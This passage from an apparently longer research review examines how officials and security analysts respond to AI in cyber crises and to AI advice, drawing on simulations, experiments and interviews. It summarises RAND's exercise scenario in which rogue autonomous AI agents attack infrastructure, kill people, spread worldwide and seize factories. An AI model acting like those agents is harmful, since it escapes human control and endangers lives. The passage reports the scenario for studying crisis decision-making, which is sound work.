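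The two accounts also differ on training. In the research note, training affects how strongly people react when AI shapes events. The Wilder School reports that experience and education moderated reactions to AI-assisted attacks but had no effect on reactions to the strategic AI. If the Wilder School's account is correct, training, the usual remedy, doesn't change how people react to the strategic AI, which is where they need it most.

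### An AI in charge of the decision

Whyte's *Bolts from the blue*, in *International Relations*, covers two large simulations with military and policy professionals. According to the VCU Wilder School, the simulations compared a crisis without AI, one in which AI supported decisions, and one in which AI had the authority to make decisions by itself.

Participants hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge across several dimensions of the crisis. When AI was a tactical aid, they behaved much as people do in a traditional crisis.

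Like the election study, this one has three levels of AI involvement and calls the middle one tactical. In both, participants hesitated and requested intelligence only at the highest level. Either Whyte has found the same reaction in separate groups of people, which would strengthen the case considerably, or the two publications share some of their data. Until that is clear, it is safer to treat them as one body of evidence.

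The finding about the AI aid is these experiments' closest evidence on how people weigh an AI-generated plan, but it does not show how participants used the AI's output. They might have used it carefully, ignored it, or accepted it as readily as a colleague's briefing. Each of these could lead to the same behavior as in a traditional crisis, and only participants' response to bad advice would distinguish them.

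### Whose AI was it?

Officials can hesitate both when their own side uses AI and when an adversary does, but for different reasons. Only their own side's AI gives them a recommendation to accept or reject.

A hospital duty director's hesitation could be algorithm aversion when the AI is the hospital's own tool, but not when the AI is the intruder. Suppose the hospital's AI has the authority to disconnect machines, and the director holds back from letting it act. He may doubt its reasoning, or worry that he will answer for a decision he did not make. He wants to know about the tool, such as how often it has been wrong and whether he can reverse what it does. If the hospital uses no AI but the intruder is an AI agent, he holds back because he is unsure what the attacker will do next, and he wants to know more about the attacker.

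In the election simulation, the attackers had the AI. The hackers were human in the control version, used AI in the tactical version, and had an AI behind their campaign in the strategic version. The research note's description of AI as a "limited aide to human analysis" would better fit a defender's tool, but the scenario as the Wilder School describes it leaves little room for one. The study therefore tested how people respond to a threat and cannot show whether they trust AI advice.

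The 2023 experiments were almost certainly about AI used by the participants' own side. Whyte framed them around using AI to automate defence and intelligence tasks, measured how people judged the AI's input, and drew conclusions about overseeing a country's own AI systems. The 2022 chapter appears to have the same focus.

It is less clear whose AI the simulations in *Bolts from the blue* involved. The Wilder School introduces the paper with a crisis in which an unfamiliar AI system is "suddenly part of the toolbox", and describes the AI as a decision-support tool or as holding authority, which suggests it was the participants' own. But if the simulations overlap with the election study, the AI in charge may have been the enemy's.

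The evidence on how officials treat their own side's AI comes mainly from the 2023 experiments, and *Bolts from the blue* probably adds to it. The evidence that officials hesitate over an AI acting alone is clearest in the study where the AI was the enemy. A military commander who reads that professionals "hesitate when AI is in charge" should not assume that her staff will be slow to approve their own planning software's proposals.

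### RAND's rogue-AI exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the research organisation RAND about a crisis in which nobody controls the attacking AI. RAND ran the exercise four times, with different players each time, over two months beginning in spring 2025. Players acted as members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Each run lasted two hours and had 11 to 14 players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere. Current or former officials made up all 11 players in the fourth run but only one of the 12 in the third.

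In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, there are reports of similar attacks around the world, and the government does not know who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking control of factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

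The players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that players favoured | Place of China in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and respond assertively, to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly across borders to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading | Necessary partner |

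Players thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help in containing a rogue AI. They therefore wanted a way to identify the attacker quickly, and looked for measures that would make sense whoever it was. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

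Players discussed the attacker's identity in all four runs, so the finding is fairly solid for this scenario. But the organisers prompted this discussion by building the first turn around uncertainty about who the attacker was and asking players how they would respond. The wide differences between the responses are more informative. If players had shut down the same networks whoever they suspected, identity would have appeared to matter much less.

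Like Whyte's participants, RAND's players wanted more information. They asked which systems were most at risk, whether the government could shut down only some of them, and what the economic side effects would be. But they said that not knowing whether more attacks were coming would push them towards a more aggressive response, and towards preventive action even if it was disruptive. Once they learned that the attacker was a rogue AI, players in all four runs wanted to strike back but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

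Players in RAND's exercise did not show the hesitation seen in the election simulation, but the two exercises differ in too many ways to say why. In RAND's scenario, people had already died, and the group had to give the president a recommendation. Election interference usually moves more slowly and leaves more time to ask questions. RAND also had no comparison group facing a human attacker. The attacker's identity changed between the two turns, but so did the scale of the damage and how much players knew. Players might have wanted to hit a human group just as hard if it had taken over the same factories.

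The method has other limits. RAND analysts identified the key issues from their observations and from notes of the discussions, and the organisers changed the scenario slightly between runs. This was reasonable for RAND's purpose, which was to learn what officials would need in a crisis, but the results cannot be used to estimate how often officials would choose a given response.

No AI adviser took part, and the players' fictional staffs supplied the courses of action. But in every run, at least some players argued that defending against attacks of this kind would probably require AI as well. They also wanted to be able to analyse hostile AI models quickly and work out where they came from, possibly in partnership with AI companies. Officials in such a crisis might therefore ask for AI help in judging where the attack came from, the judgment on which their other decisions depended.

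This suggests that a policymaker should first check what an AI-generated plan assumes about the attacker. A plan to deter China could be feasible, complete and well argued, and still be disastrous if the attacker was a rogue AI, because the plan would destroy the cooperation with China needed to contain the AI. Even if she can't check the technical steps, she can identify the plan's assumption about the attacker and ask what she would do differently if it were wrong.

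Smith and colleagues plan further runs, some of which may let players identify the attacker quickly. If the organisers gave that ability to randomly chosen groups and kept the rest of the scenario the same, they could measure how much it changes decisions.

### Human control or novelty?

Perceived human control could explain many of Whyte's results. People may act readily when they believe a person is directing the AI and hold back when they believe nobody is. This fits the 2023 finding that participants acted on less information when they perceived human involvement. It also fits the later findings that participants' behaviour was largely unchanged when AI was an aid, but they hesitated when it was in charge.

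The results on expertise are harder to reconcile. In the 2023 study, technical expertise helped less when participants perceived a human in the loop. In the election simulation, according to the Wilder School, experience and education mattered when human hackers used AI but not when AI ran the campaign. So human involvement made expertise less useful in one study, while in the other, expertise seems to have mattered only when humans were involved.

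Differences between the two studies could reconcile their results. Judging whether intelligence is credible is a different task from choosing a response to a crisis, technical expertise is different from general experience and education, and the AI was probably on different sides. But each of these differences means that human control works differently in different settings, so human control can't be the whole explanation.

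It is also unclear why human control should matter when the humans are enemies. A reviewer on your own side is reassuring because they might catch an error, but a foreign hacker doesn't offer that protection. If officials respond more decisively to an AI controlled by a hacker, it is more likely because they know something about how people behave. Human attackers have recognisable aims, and threats can deter them.

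The rival explanation is familiarity. Security professionals have trained against human hackers, and hackers with better software are not very different. An AI-directed campaign is much less like anything they have practised, so they doubt their training and ask for more information. Novelty would also explain why education did not help against the strategic AI, since the courses presumably did not cover it. The 2023 results fit too, though less naturally. Technical experts may find AI less strange than others do, and a human in the loop may make an unfamiliar process seem ordinary and less dependent on special knowledge.

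In *Bolts from the blue*, Whyte attributes officials' reactions to the novelty of AI, by which he means more than lack of exposure. In his view, a novel tool creates uncertainty about what it can do, who is in command and who bears moral responsibility. Showing leaders the technology beforehand would therefore not resolve all of this uncertainty. A general might have watched an AI planner work for months and know exactly how well it performs, but still not know whether she or the software's developer is responsible for the civilians it harms.

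Two of Whyte's three uncertainties, command and responsibility, are about human control, so the explanations overlap. His experiments also have trouble separating the two explanations. An AI in charge is both less subject to human control and less familiar than an AI that assists people, so either factor could account for any difference between the conditions.

A better test would separate the effect of human control from the effect of novelty. It could compare a firewall rule that has automatically blocked known malicious addresses for ten years with a new AI planner that needs an officer's approval for every step. The firewall rule is familiar but acts without human approval, while the planner is unfamiliar but under human control. If officials hesitate more over the firewall rule, control matters more than novelty, and if they hesitate more over the planner, the reverse is true.

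If officials are reluctant because AI is unfamiliar, their reluctance should fade as they use it in their daily work, and results from even a few years ago may already overstate it. Reluctance that comes from the absence of a responsible person should persist, though an organisation could reduce it by adding a human reviewer. The 2023 experiments suggest that people might then check the AI's output less carefully.

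Participants may also have hesitated because they took "an AI is orchestrating this" to mean that the enemy was unusually capable. In that case, they would have been just as cautious about an elite human unit. Adding such a unit as a fourth version of the threat would show whether the caution was a response to AI itself.

RAND's second turn is hard to reconcile with any of these explanations. The rogue agents were beyond human control, entirely novel and very capable, and the players still wanted to attack them. Perhaps people stop hesitating when the damage is severe enough, or when their group must produce a recommendation within the hour.

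Differences in human control cannot explain why a minority in the election simulation acted rashly while others held back, because everyone in the strategic version faced the same AI with the same absence of human control. Novelty does not explain it either. People who expect AI to take over would be less surprised to meet an AI running an attack, but people who are not surprised should fall back on their training, and this group acted against it. Whyte suggests that expecting AI to take over changes how people see their own abilities. Officials who believe human expertise is obsolete have little reason to follow their training.

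## Is the same cyber advice valued less when it is labelled as coming from AI?

Whyte's simulations varied how much an AI did in a crisis. Researchers in the Netherlands have run a narrower test, changing only the stated source of security advice. In one experiment, people disagreed more often with advice labelled as coming from AI, and in a pilot study they trusted it less. Neither study put participants in a crisis, where the label might have a different effect.

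### Eight threat reports

In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, Van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) asked 57 computer science master's students from two universities to assess software flaws. The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes reports on such flaws and rates the likelihood that attackers will exploit each one as low, medium or high. Its staff base the rating on their total score across ten questions, such as whether attack code is available.

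The students had three hours of lectures and practised with the scoring scheme. The next day, each of them read eight shortened reports with the NCSC's rating removed. Every report came with a recommendation of "medium" or "high". Half of the recommendations were correct, matching the NCSC's rating, and half were wrong. Half were attributed to "A. Milliband", described as a senior analyst with over 15 years of experience, and half to "HackHunter", described as "an established ML [machine learning] algorithm with high accuracy scores".

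The researchers then estimated what made a student disagree with a recommendation:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{disagree})}{P(\text{agree})} = \beta_0 + 0.65\,A + 0.35\,R + 0.13\,M - 0.71\,S$$

$A$ is 1 if the recommendation came from the AI, $R$ is 1 if it reversed the NCSC's rating, $M$ is 1 if the student had experience with machine learning, and $S$ is 1 if the student had experience with security. Each is 0 otherwise. The constant $\beta_0$ sets the general level of disagreement.

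The AI label multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 1.9 (p = 0.001). If students disagreed with 40% of the recommendations attributed to a human, they would disagree with about 56% of those attributed to AI. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is 47% to 65%, so it is much more certain that the label increased disagreement than by how much.

Security experience roughly halved the odds of disagreeing with the advice (p = 0.003), which would lower a 40% chance of disagreement to about 25%. The experienced students agreed more with advice in general, and the researchers found no significant evidence that they were better at rejecting the reversed ratings. The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the estimate treats 456 judgments as independent although experience varied only between the 57 students who made them. Experience with machine learning made no detectable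 difference. Neither result shows whether expertise narrows the gap between the two labels, because the equation gives each kind of experience the same effect on human and AI advice.

Students were not good at spotting wrong advice. Reversing a rating would raise disagreement from 40% to only about 49%, and the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The students also rated how biased each report and recommendation seemed. The label made no difference to these ratings, although it did affect other responses. An equivalence test confirmed that the ratings for the two sources were close. Students thought a recommendation was biased when they disagreed with it, whatever its label.

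The main result calls for caution because the human and AI sources were recommended on different grounds. The human had 15 years of experience and the AI had "high accuracy scores", so students may have been deferring to seniority more than to a human being.

A bigger worry is how the researchers paired sources with ratings. In the plan for the first university's students, the human always recommended "medium" and the AI always recommended "high", whatever the NCSC had said. A student who thought most of the flaws deserved a "medium" would have disagreed with the AI more often without caring about the label. The paper also defines the four opposite combinations, but describes the design at the second university as the same. If the second group saw the opposite combinations, the problem would partly cancel out. Otherwise, nobody can separate dislike of the AI from a preference for lower ratings.

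### The Utrecht pilot

Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study on more ordinary decisions, such as what to do about a suspicious email or a request to approve a software update. Each decision came with one safe and one unsafe piece of advice. The researchers attributed the same advice to either an AI system or a cybersecurity adviser, and participants trusted it less when it was labelled as coming from AI.

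The university gives no sample size and no figure for the gap, and does not say whether participants chose differently. Its warning that people won't follow advice from tools they don't trust is therefore a prediction. It may be right, but trust and choices can come apart. In Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants discussed a donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more rational than the human adviser, yet donations were about the same in all three groups. (People may have settled views about giving to charity, so this is a hard case for any adviser.)

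### Advice in a crisis

Two related experiments measured how quickly people responded to advice from a human or an AI. Participants made a decision, received advice and decided again. The first experiment, with about 115 people, compared crises with ordinary situations. The second, with about 260, compared a human adviser with a humanlike AI and a plain AI.

Response times did not differ significantly between human and AI advisers in either experiment, so they give no sign that people accepted the AI's advice with less scrutiny. They also cannot show whose advice people followed. People in the first experiment responded faster in crises, probably because they had a time limit in crises but not in ordinary situations.

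*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* does report a difference in trust. In two online experiments with 599 residents of China, people trusted government warnings more than AI warnings. When the two conflicted, they tended to follow the more severe warning. But a government has legal authority and a duty to warn, so the two sources differ in much more than whether a human wrote the message.

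| | Participants | Task | Outcome | Result for AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van Gerwen and colleagues | 57 students | Rate software flaws | Agreement with the recommendation | More disagreement |
| Utrecht University | Number not given | Everyday security dilemmas | Stated trust | Less trust |
| Two timed experiments | About 115 and 260 people | Decide again after advice | Response time | No significant difference from human advice |
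| *Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* | 599 residents of China | Respond to disaster warnings | Trust and intention to act | Less trust than in government |

A deadline might change how people treat advice labelled as coming from AI. Van Gerwen's students had up to two hours for eight reports, and 95% said that was enough. People with less time may accept advice that they would otherwise look for reasons to reject. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) likewise discusses how pressure can increase overreliance on AI. But a deadline could also make people rely more on human advice, in which case the gap between the labels might stay the same.

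How the human adviser is described may matter as much. Students could easily value an AI's advice less than that of a senior analyst with 15 years of experience, but more than that of an adviser with no stated qualifications. Agreement with the advice is also a loose measure of its influence, since a student might have reached the recommended rating anyway.

In a meta-analysis summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but showed no significant preference when they only judged its content. The preference weakened when the decision had little personal relevance. If this pattern holds in crises, human advice should have a large advantage in a real crisis, and an experiment with an imagined crisis could understate that advantage.

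Researchers could test the effect of time pressure by giving people the same threat reports with and without a deadline. They could also test the effect of the human adviser's standing by describing the adviser as a senior expert to some people and a junior colleague to others.

### How a label could change a decision

Return to the hospital's duty director, who has a plan to cut the network off. Let $p$ be his estimate of the probability that the plan is sound, $B$ the benefit of approving a sound plan and $L$ the cost of approving a flawed one. Measured against doing nothing, approval is worthwhile if

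$$pB > (1-p)L, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{L}{B+L}.$$

With invented values of 60 for $B$ and 90 for $L$, he should approve any plan he thinks is more than 60% likely to be sound.

The label may change how competent the director thinks the planner is, and therefore $p$, the probability he gives the plan of being sound. Suppose he gives the plan a 75% chance of being sound if it comes from a senior analyst and 65% if it comes from an AI. He trusts the AI less but approves the plan either way. If he gave the AI's plan only 55%, he would refuse it. Lower trust changes his decision only if it takes $p$ below his threshold for approval, so a study could find that the AI label reduces trust without changing choices.

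There is some direct evidence that beliefs about competence matter. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* found that people's readiness to take advice from a person or an algorithm was consistent with how confident they thought each was. F-Secure's *Consumers don't fully trust AI* reported that 42% of consumers surveyed named inaccurate or misleading answers as their biggest concern about AI assistants, though F-Secure sells security products and the respondents were not analysts.

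**Accountability.** A senior analyst who will have to explain a mistake has a reason to check her work, and the director can phone her with questions. He may therefore give her plan a higher $p$ even if he thinks the software is technically as good. Whyte's 2022 chapter fits this explanation. According to van Gerwen and colleagues' summary, participants in a cyber conflict scenario were given the same information but showed algorithm aversion unless they perceived a human in the loop.

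The human's apparent role may also matter. Participants in *Label Over Logic* (2026), who judged comments for faulty reasoning, trusted comments labelled as human 0.76 points more on the trust scale than those labelled as AI. A mixed label that the paper calls "Human+AI" closed about 60% of that gap, but "AI+Human" closed little of it. If readers took the order to show who led the writing, they might trust a plan less when told that an officer reviewed an AI's work than when told that an officer wrote it with AI help.

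People may also follow a human's advice for social reasons. An analyst may feel awkward contradicting a senior colleague but not software. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* found that humans and AI were about equally influential as sources of information, but that people felt more pressure to conform to human advisers when both were equally reliable. This difference did not recur when the advisers' accuracy varied.

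**Blame.** The label can also change $L$, the loss from a failure, for the director personally. Suppose the hospital's board would forgive him for following a senior analyst's bad plan but not an AI's. If that adds 60 points to $L$, he needs to be 71% sure before approving the AI's plan. If he is 65% sure of both plans, he would then approve the analyst's and refuse the AI's. More training on the tool would not change his mind, because he does not doubt the tool.

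Blame can also make him more willing to follow the AI. If the board accepted "I followed the approved system" as a defence, and this cut his cost by 30 points, he would need to be only 50% sure. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) describes similar possibilities for managers who answer to someone else. A manager may expect that person to value an algorithm's objectivity, or to judge its errors more harshly than a human's.

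*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports on an experiment with 440 people in which advice presented as coming from AI was linked to lower confidence in their own judgments, especially among those who rejected it. A director who overrules the software may be less sure of himself if the crisis requires another decision soon afterwards.

Fear of blame probably explains little of the result with the threat reports, since the students received course credit and nobody's network was at risk. Their disagreement more likely reflects deference to a senior person or beliefs about competence. Van Gerwen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the students reacted to the label itself or to assumptions about quality, transparency or accountability.

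### Is it a mistake to discount AI advice?

In the threat-report experiment, both sources were wrong half of the time, so the label carried no information about quality. The students could not know this, because they had only a one-line description of an unfamiliar algorithm and no record of its performance. A student who had seen similar software fail therefore had a reason to doubt it.

Whether such doubt does harm depends on how often the advice is right. Suppose a share $s$ of an AI's plans is sound, and a label makes people reject an extra share $d$ of sound and flawed plans alike. The proportion of correct decisions then changes by

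$$d\,(1-2s).$$

In the earlier example, 70% of the 200 plans are sound. If an AI label led decision-makers to reject an extra 15% of both sound and flawed plans, they would block 9 more flawed plans and 21 more sound ones, a net loss of 12 correct decisions. If only 30% of the plans were sound, the same effect would produce a net gain of 12. If half were sound, as in the experiment, the gains and losses would cancel out.

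So an AI can be less reliable than a human expert and still be worth following. If the senior analyst is right 90% of the time and the software 70%, the director should trust the software less. But if he cannot tell its good plans from its bad ones, and following a bad plan does as much harm as rejecting a good one, turning down more of its plans makes him worse off. If a wrong disconnection does far more damage than a missed warning, the threshold above implies that he should require more than a 50% chance that a plan is right before following it.

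People can also continue to distrust AI advice after the problem that justified their distrust has been fixed. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from a research programme at Paderborn University, describes an experiment in which the quality of AI advice got worse and later improved. Participants noticed the errors and trusted the AI less, and their trust did not return to its original level when the advice improved. Security staff who had received poor plans from an AI tool might likewise keep rejecting its plans after an update had fixed the fault.

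### From a rating to a whole plan

Van Gerwen and colleagues call their experiment preliminary and think it applies most to junior analysts in a security operations centre. The students chose between two ratings of one flaw using a scoring scheme they had just learned, while an official approving a plan has to weigh objectives, side effects and legal limits, for which no such scheme exists. The official probably also knows the staff presenting the plan, and may know how the tool performed last time.

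Swapping labels on identical text also leaves out differences in how AI and human advisers write, which officials would meet in practice. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) varied the style of financial advice while keeping its facts, figures and reasoning constant. Even without labels, the 285 participants rated the expert style above the AI style on 8 of 10 measures. Correct labels made little difference, while false ones raised the AI-style advice's ratings for overall quality and fit to the situation. If the same is true of cyber plans, removing the AI label would not remove all of the disadvantage, because readers would still react to the writing style.

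Officials can also change a plan, which neither Dutch study allowed for. They might approve the AI-labelled and human-labelled versions equally often, but remove the riskiest step from the AI-labelled version.

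## When do cyber analysts follow AI advice that is wrong?

Half of the recommendations in van Gerwen and colleagues' experiment were wrong, and the students rejected the wrong ones only slightly more often than the correct ones. Studies in which people work with an actual AI tool are mostly smaller and less controlled. They suggest that analysts accept wrong advice when they think checking it isn't worth the effort, but none of them reliably measures how often that happens.

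### Students with a language model

In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave six security tasks to 21 master's students. Eleven worked unaided, and ten could use any language model they liked. The tasks followed the topics of a professional certification exam and ranged from spotting phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or access) to matching defences with types of attack.

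The model helped most with a legitimate email. Only 18% of the unaided students (2 of 11) recognised it as harmless, compared with 88% of those with a model (probably 7 of 8, since 88% isn't possible with ten). A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, even in groups this small. The unaided students may have been suspicious of everything because the questions were about phishing. On the other phishing questions, they scored between 64% and 100%, and those with a model scored between 88% and 100%.

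Both groups did well on the medium-difficulty multiple-choice questions, though the students with a model were more consistent. When rating responses to an incident, they preferred isolating the affected machines and disabling the compromised accounts over blocking all outgoing internet traffic. That preference is closer to the hospital's merged option than to its full disconnection.

The model helped less on the hard tasks. The correct answer to one question was to share threat intelligence, but several students with a model chose automated response or deception technology. They also often recommended redundancy (spare systems that keep a service running) against stealthy long-term intruders and previously unknown flaws, though it offers little protection against either. Some students without a model did better on the hardest tasks than students with one.

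Pekaric and colleagues connect such errors to automation bias, but their experiment can't establish the link. They planted no wrong advice, and they compared the students' answers with the correct ones rather than with the models' advice. A student who chose deception technology may have copied a wrong answer or misread a right one. Some students also answered several questions without consulting a model. The groups may have differed from the start, too, since the researchers do not mention random assignment and the unaided students were on average more than four years older.

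The paper also reports that students with more "behavioral resilience", which it defines as the ability to keep one's autonomy and resist overreliance, benefited more from the models. But the researchers measured resilience with the Brief Resilience Scale, which consists of six statements about how well a person bounces back from stress, each scored from 1 to 5. People who recover quickly from stress can still accept everything a chatbot writes.

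Resilience scores correlated with accuracy at $r = 0.86$ among students with a model and $r = 0.49$ among those without. With groups of ten and eleven people, the difference is not statistically significant (p is about 0.14). The students with a model also had nearly identical resilience scores, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30. A scoring error may be the reason. Agreeing with three of the six statements indicates low resilience, so researchers have to reverse those scores before adding them up. The paper mentions only a sum, and both group averages are close to 18, roughly what the sum would be without the reversal.

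### Confident wording and early mistakes

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) reproduced an analyst's working conditions more closely. Participants worked through a stream of alerts in a simulated security operations centre, where an AI tool recommended a severity rating for each alert and briefly explained why. Some recommendations were deliberately misleading.

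Some participants accepted the tool's recommendations increasingly quickly and scrutinised them less. Others saw a misleading recommendation early on and kept checking and overriding the tool even after it improved. Participants were more likely to accept recommendations worded assertively than those worded with hedges. They moved towards automatic acceptance faster when they saw a run of high-confidence recommendations, and more slowly when confidence levels were mixed. Sceptical participants took cautious phrasing as confirmation of their doubts.

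This is weak evidence. Malamas and Koutras do not report how many people took part, how large the effects were or whether they were statistically significant, and some participants were not security analysts. Everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same early errors from the tool, so the people who "encountered" an error may have been those who noticed it. People who notice errors early would probably check more later anyway. The paper also does not separate acceptance of right and wrong recommendations, so "overreliance" is an interpretation of faster and more frequent acceptance.

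Other findings on wording are mixed. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025), a review of experiments in many fields, cites one study in which assertive language increased reliance without increasing trust and another in which it had no direct effect.

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) cites an experiment in which showing an AI's confidence helped people when the AI was well calibrated and hurt them when it was not. An analyst who gives more weight to a confident recommendation may therefore be using the tool sensibly, provided its designers have made it sound confident only when the evidence is strong.

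### Automation bias in military cyber-intelligence

A dissertation on automation bias in military cyber-intelligence gives much larger numbers. The research had four phases, and the abstract states the number of participants for only one.

| Phase | Method | Human participants? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of 30 government oversight documents and three databases of cyber incidents and flaws | No | Only 2 of the 30 documents explicitly addressed automation bias |
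| 2 | Experiment on three ways to reduce the bias | Yes, 156 | The best one raised accuracy by 13 percentage points |
| 3 | Computer model of 100 scenarios | No | Escalation rose with the rate at which bias spread ($r = 0.60$) |
| 4 | 50 exercises between attackers and defenders | Unclear | Analyst and AI together detected more than either alone |

The second phase, which is the most relevant, tested three interventions against a control group: adversarial questioning of the AI's output, generating alternative scenarios, and aids for reasoning about probability. The tasks involved intercepted signals, geospatial intelligence or open sources, and the evidence varied in how ambiguous it was. Adversarial questioning worked best, and it helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

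If the 156 participants were divided evenly, each condition had 39 people, and the 95% confidence interval for the 13-point gain runs from roughly 8 to 18 points. The gain equals 1.3 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. However, higher accuracy does not prove that automation bias fell, because distrusting all of the AI's advice would also improve accuracy if the AI was usually wrong, and the abstract does not include its error rate. The abstract also omits the participants' occupations, so it is unclear whether the result applies to working analysts.

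The third phase studied a model rather than military staff. The correlation depends partly on the modeller's choices about how simulated members pass on a biased judgment and what makes them escalate.

In the fourth phase, the detection rate was 0.713 for analysts and AI together, 0.463 for analysts alone and 0.385 for the AI alone. But the abstract gives the number of exercises, not the number of people, so the "analysts" may have been software. Until that is settled, these figures can't be cited as human detection rates.

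The figures also imply something about errors. If the analyst and the AI missed attacks independently, and one detection was enough, together they would catch

$$1 - (1-0.463)(1-0.385) \approx 0.67.$$

The reported 0.713 is higher. Either the analyst and the AI tended to miss different attacks, or working together helped them find attacks that neither would have found alone. An analyst who defers to the AI loses that advantage, because she misses whatever it misses.

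### Why analysts stop checking

Checking takes time, and an analyst with a queue of alerts cannot check everything. A check is worthwhile if

$$q \times h \times L > C,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the advice is wrong, $h$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ the loss from following wrong advice, and $C$ the cost of the check.

Suppose the hospital's analyst thinks one recommendation in ten is wrong, a check catches 80% of errors, and each error she misses takes her team five hours to fix. Checking then saves 24 minutes on average, so a 15-minute check is worth doing. If the logs are ambiguous and she would catch only 30% of errors, checking saves 9 minutes and she should skip it. A heavy workload raises $C$, because other alerts wait while she checks this one. Confident wording lowers her estimate of $q$. If it persuades her that only one recommendation in 25 is wrong,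 the check appears to save less than 10 minutes, so she skips it. Her reasoning is sound, but her estimate of $q$ is too low because of the tool's wording.

The best evidence on how effort affects whether people check AI advice comes from outside cybersecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. People with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer.

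Time pressure may not make people more likely to abandon a correct judgment for wrong AI advice, but it may make their errors larger when they do. This was the pattern in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%. The finding on time pressure is tentative because it rests on only those 38 cases. The experts had also committed to an answer before seeing the advice, which may have made them less likely to follow it when it was wrong.

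Security staff describe similar pressures. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, 2026) interviewed 25 practitioners in 17 organisations, and almost all of them gave overreliance the highest rating among five risks of language models. They blamed factors such as time pressure, fatigue and fluent but wrong explanations. Some said analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI. One manager expected people to skip a review because the tool had been working well, and then to skip it "again and again". A few interviewees admitted they did not always verify the output. The true number may be higher, since people rarely volunteer that they skip checks.

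Wrong advice can also be hard to detect because it leaves something out. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common ways of using language models to sort alerts and found that missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete retrieval of evidence. The false-negative rate, the share of real attacks dismissed, fell from 40.4% to 3.1% after the researchers' redesign. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites research with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents in which fully automatic summaries often omitted critical details. An analyst who checks such a summary against the evidence it quotes will find no mismatch, because the missing details are in logs that the tool never mentioned.

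Experiments on students may overstate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks resembling their real work. Many of the studies that did find it used online workers, who had little reason to review the AI's advice carefully. However, Thurner's interviewees expect independent checking to weaken with constant use of AI, and a short experiment cannot reproduce that effect.

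### When everyone uses the same model

A tool can make each analyst more accurate and still make the whole group more likely to miss an attack. Suppose three hospitals face the same kind of intrusion. Without AI, each analyst misses it 20% of the time, independently of the others, so all three miss it 0.8% of the time ($0.2^3$). Now they all use one model, which also misses it 20% of the time. Each analyst catches 30% of the model's misses and otherwise follows it. Her own miss rate falls to 14%, but the chance that all three miss the intrusion rises to

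$$0.2 \times 0.7^3 \approx 6.9\%,$$

more than eight times as high as before. A second opinion from another hospital, or from the next desk, is worth less if both people consulted the same model.

Answers converged in Pekaric and colleagues' experiment. Among students with a model, 90% recommended password managers and 90% recommended a second login step, and their rankings of passwords varied less than those of unaided students. Only unaided students suggested logging in by fingerprint or face, or gave specific advice on where to place the email server. Not all of their distinctive ideas were good, since one proposed showing everyone a phishing victim's mistake. Students with a model often agreed on good advice, but several also chose the same unsuitable uses for redundancy. This supports the idea that using a model leads people to make the same errors, but the paper does not report which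 model each student used or how often two students made the same error, so the size of the effect is unknown.

An attacker who finds a method of intrusion that gets past one widely used model may be able to use it against every organisation that relies on that model. Thurner's interviewees worried about a related case, in which a skilled group uses tools that no model has been trained on. Such an attack would probably get past many organisations' models at once, when those organisations would most need an independent view.

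Asking a model to check its own work may not help. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found that a model could introduce new errors when it reviewed its own reasoning in the same conversation. The redesigned system used the same model but had it review the conclusion in a separate context, with stricter evidence requirements for closing an alert. Its miss rate was much lower, which suggests that some errors come from how a system gathers and reviews evidence rather than from fixed limits of the model. However, the redesign changed several things at once, so the separate review may account for only part of the improvement.

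### How practitioners divide the work

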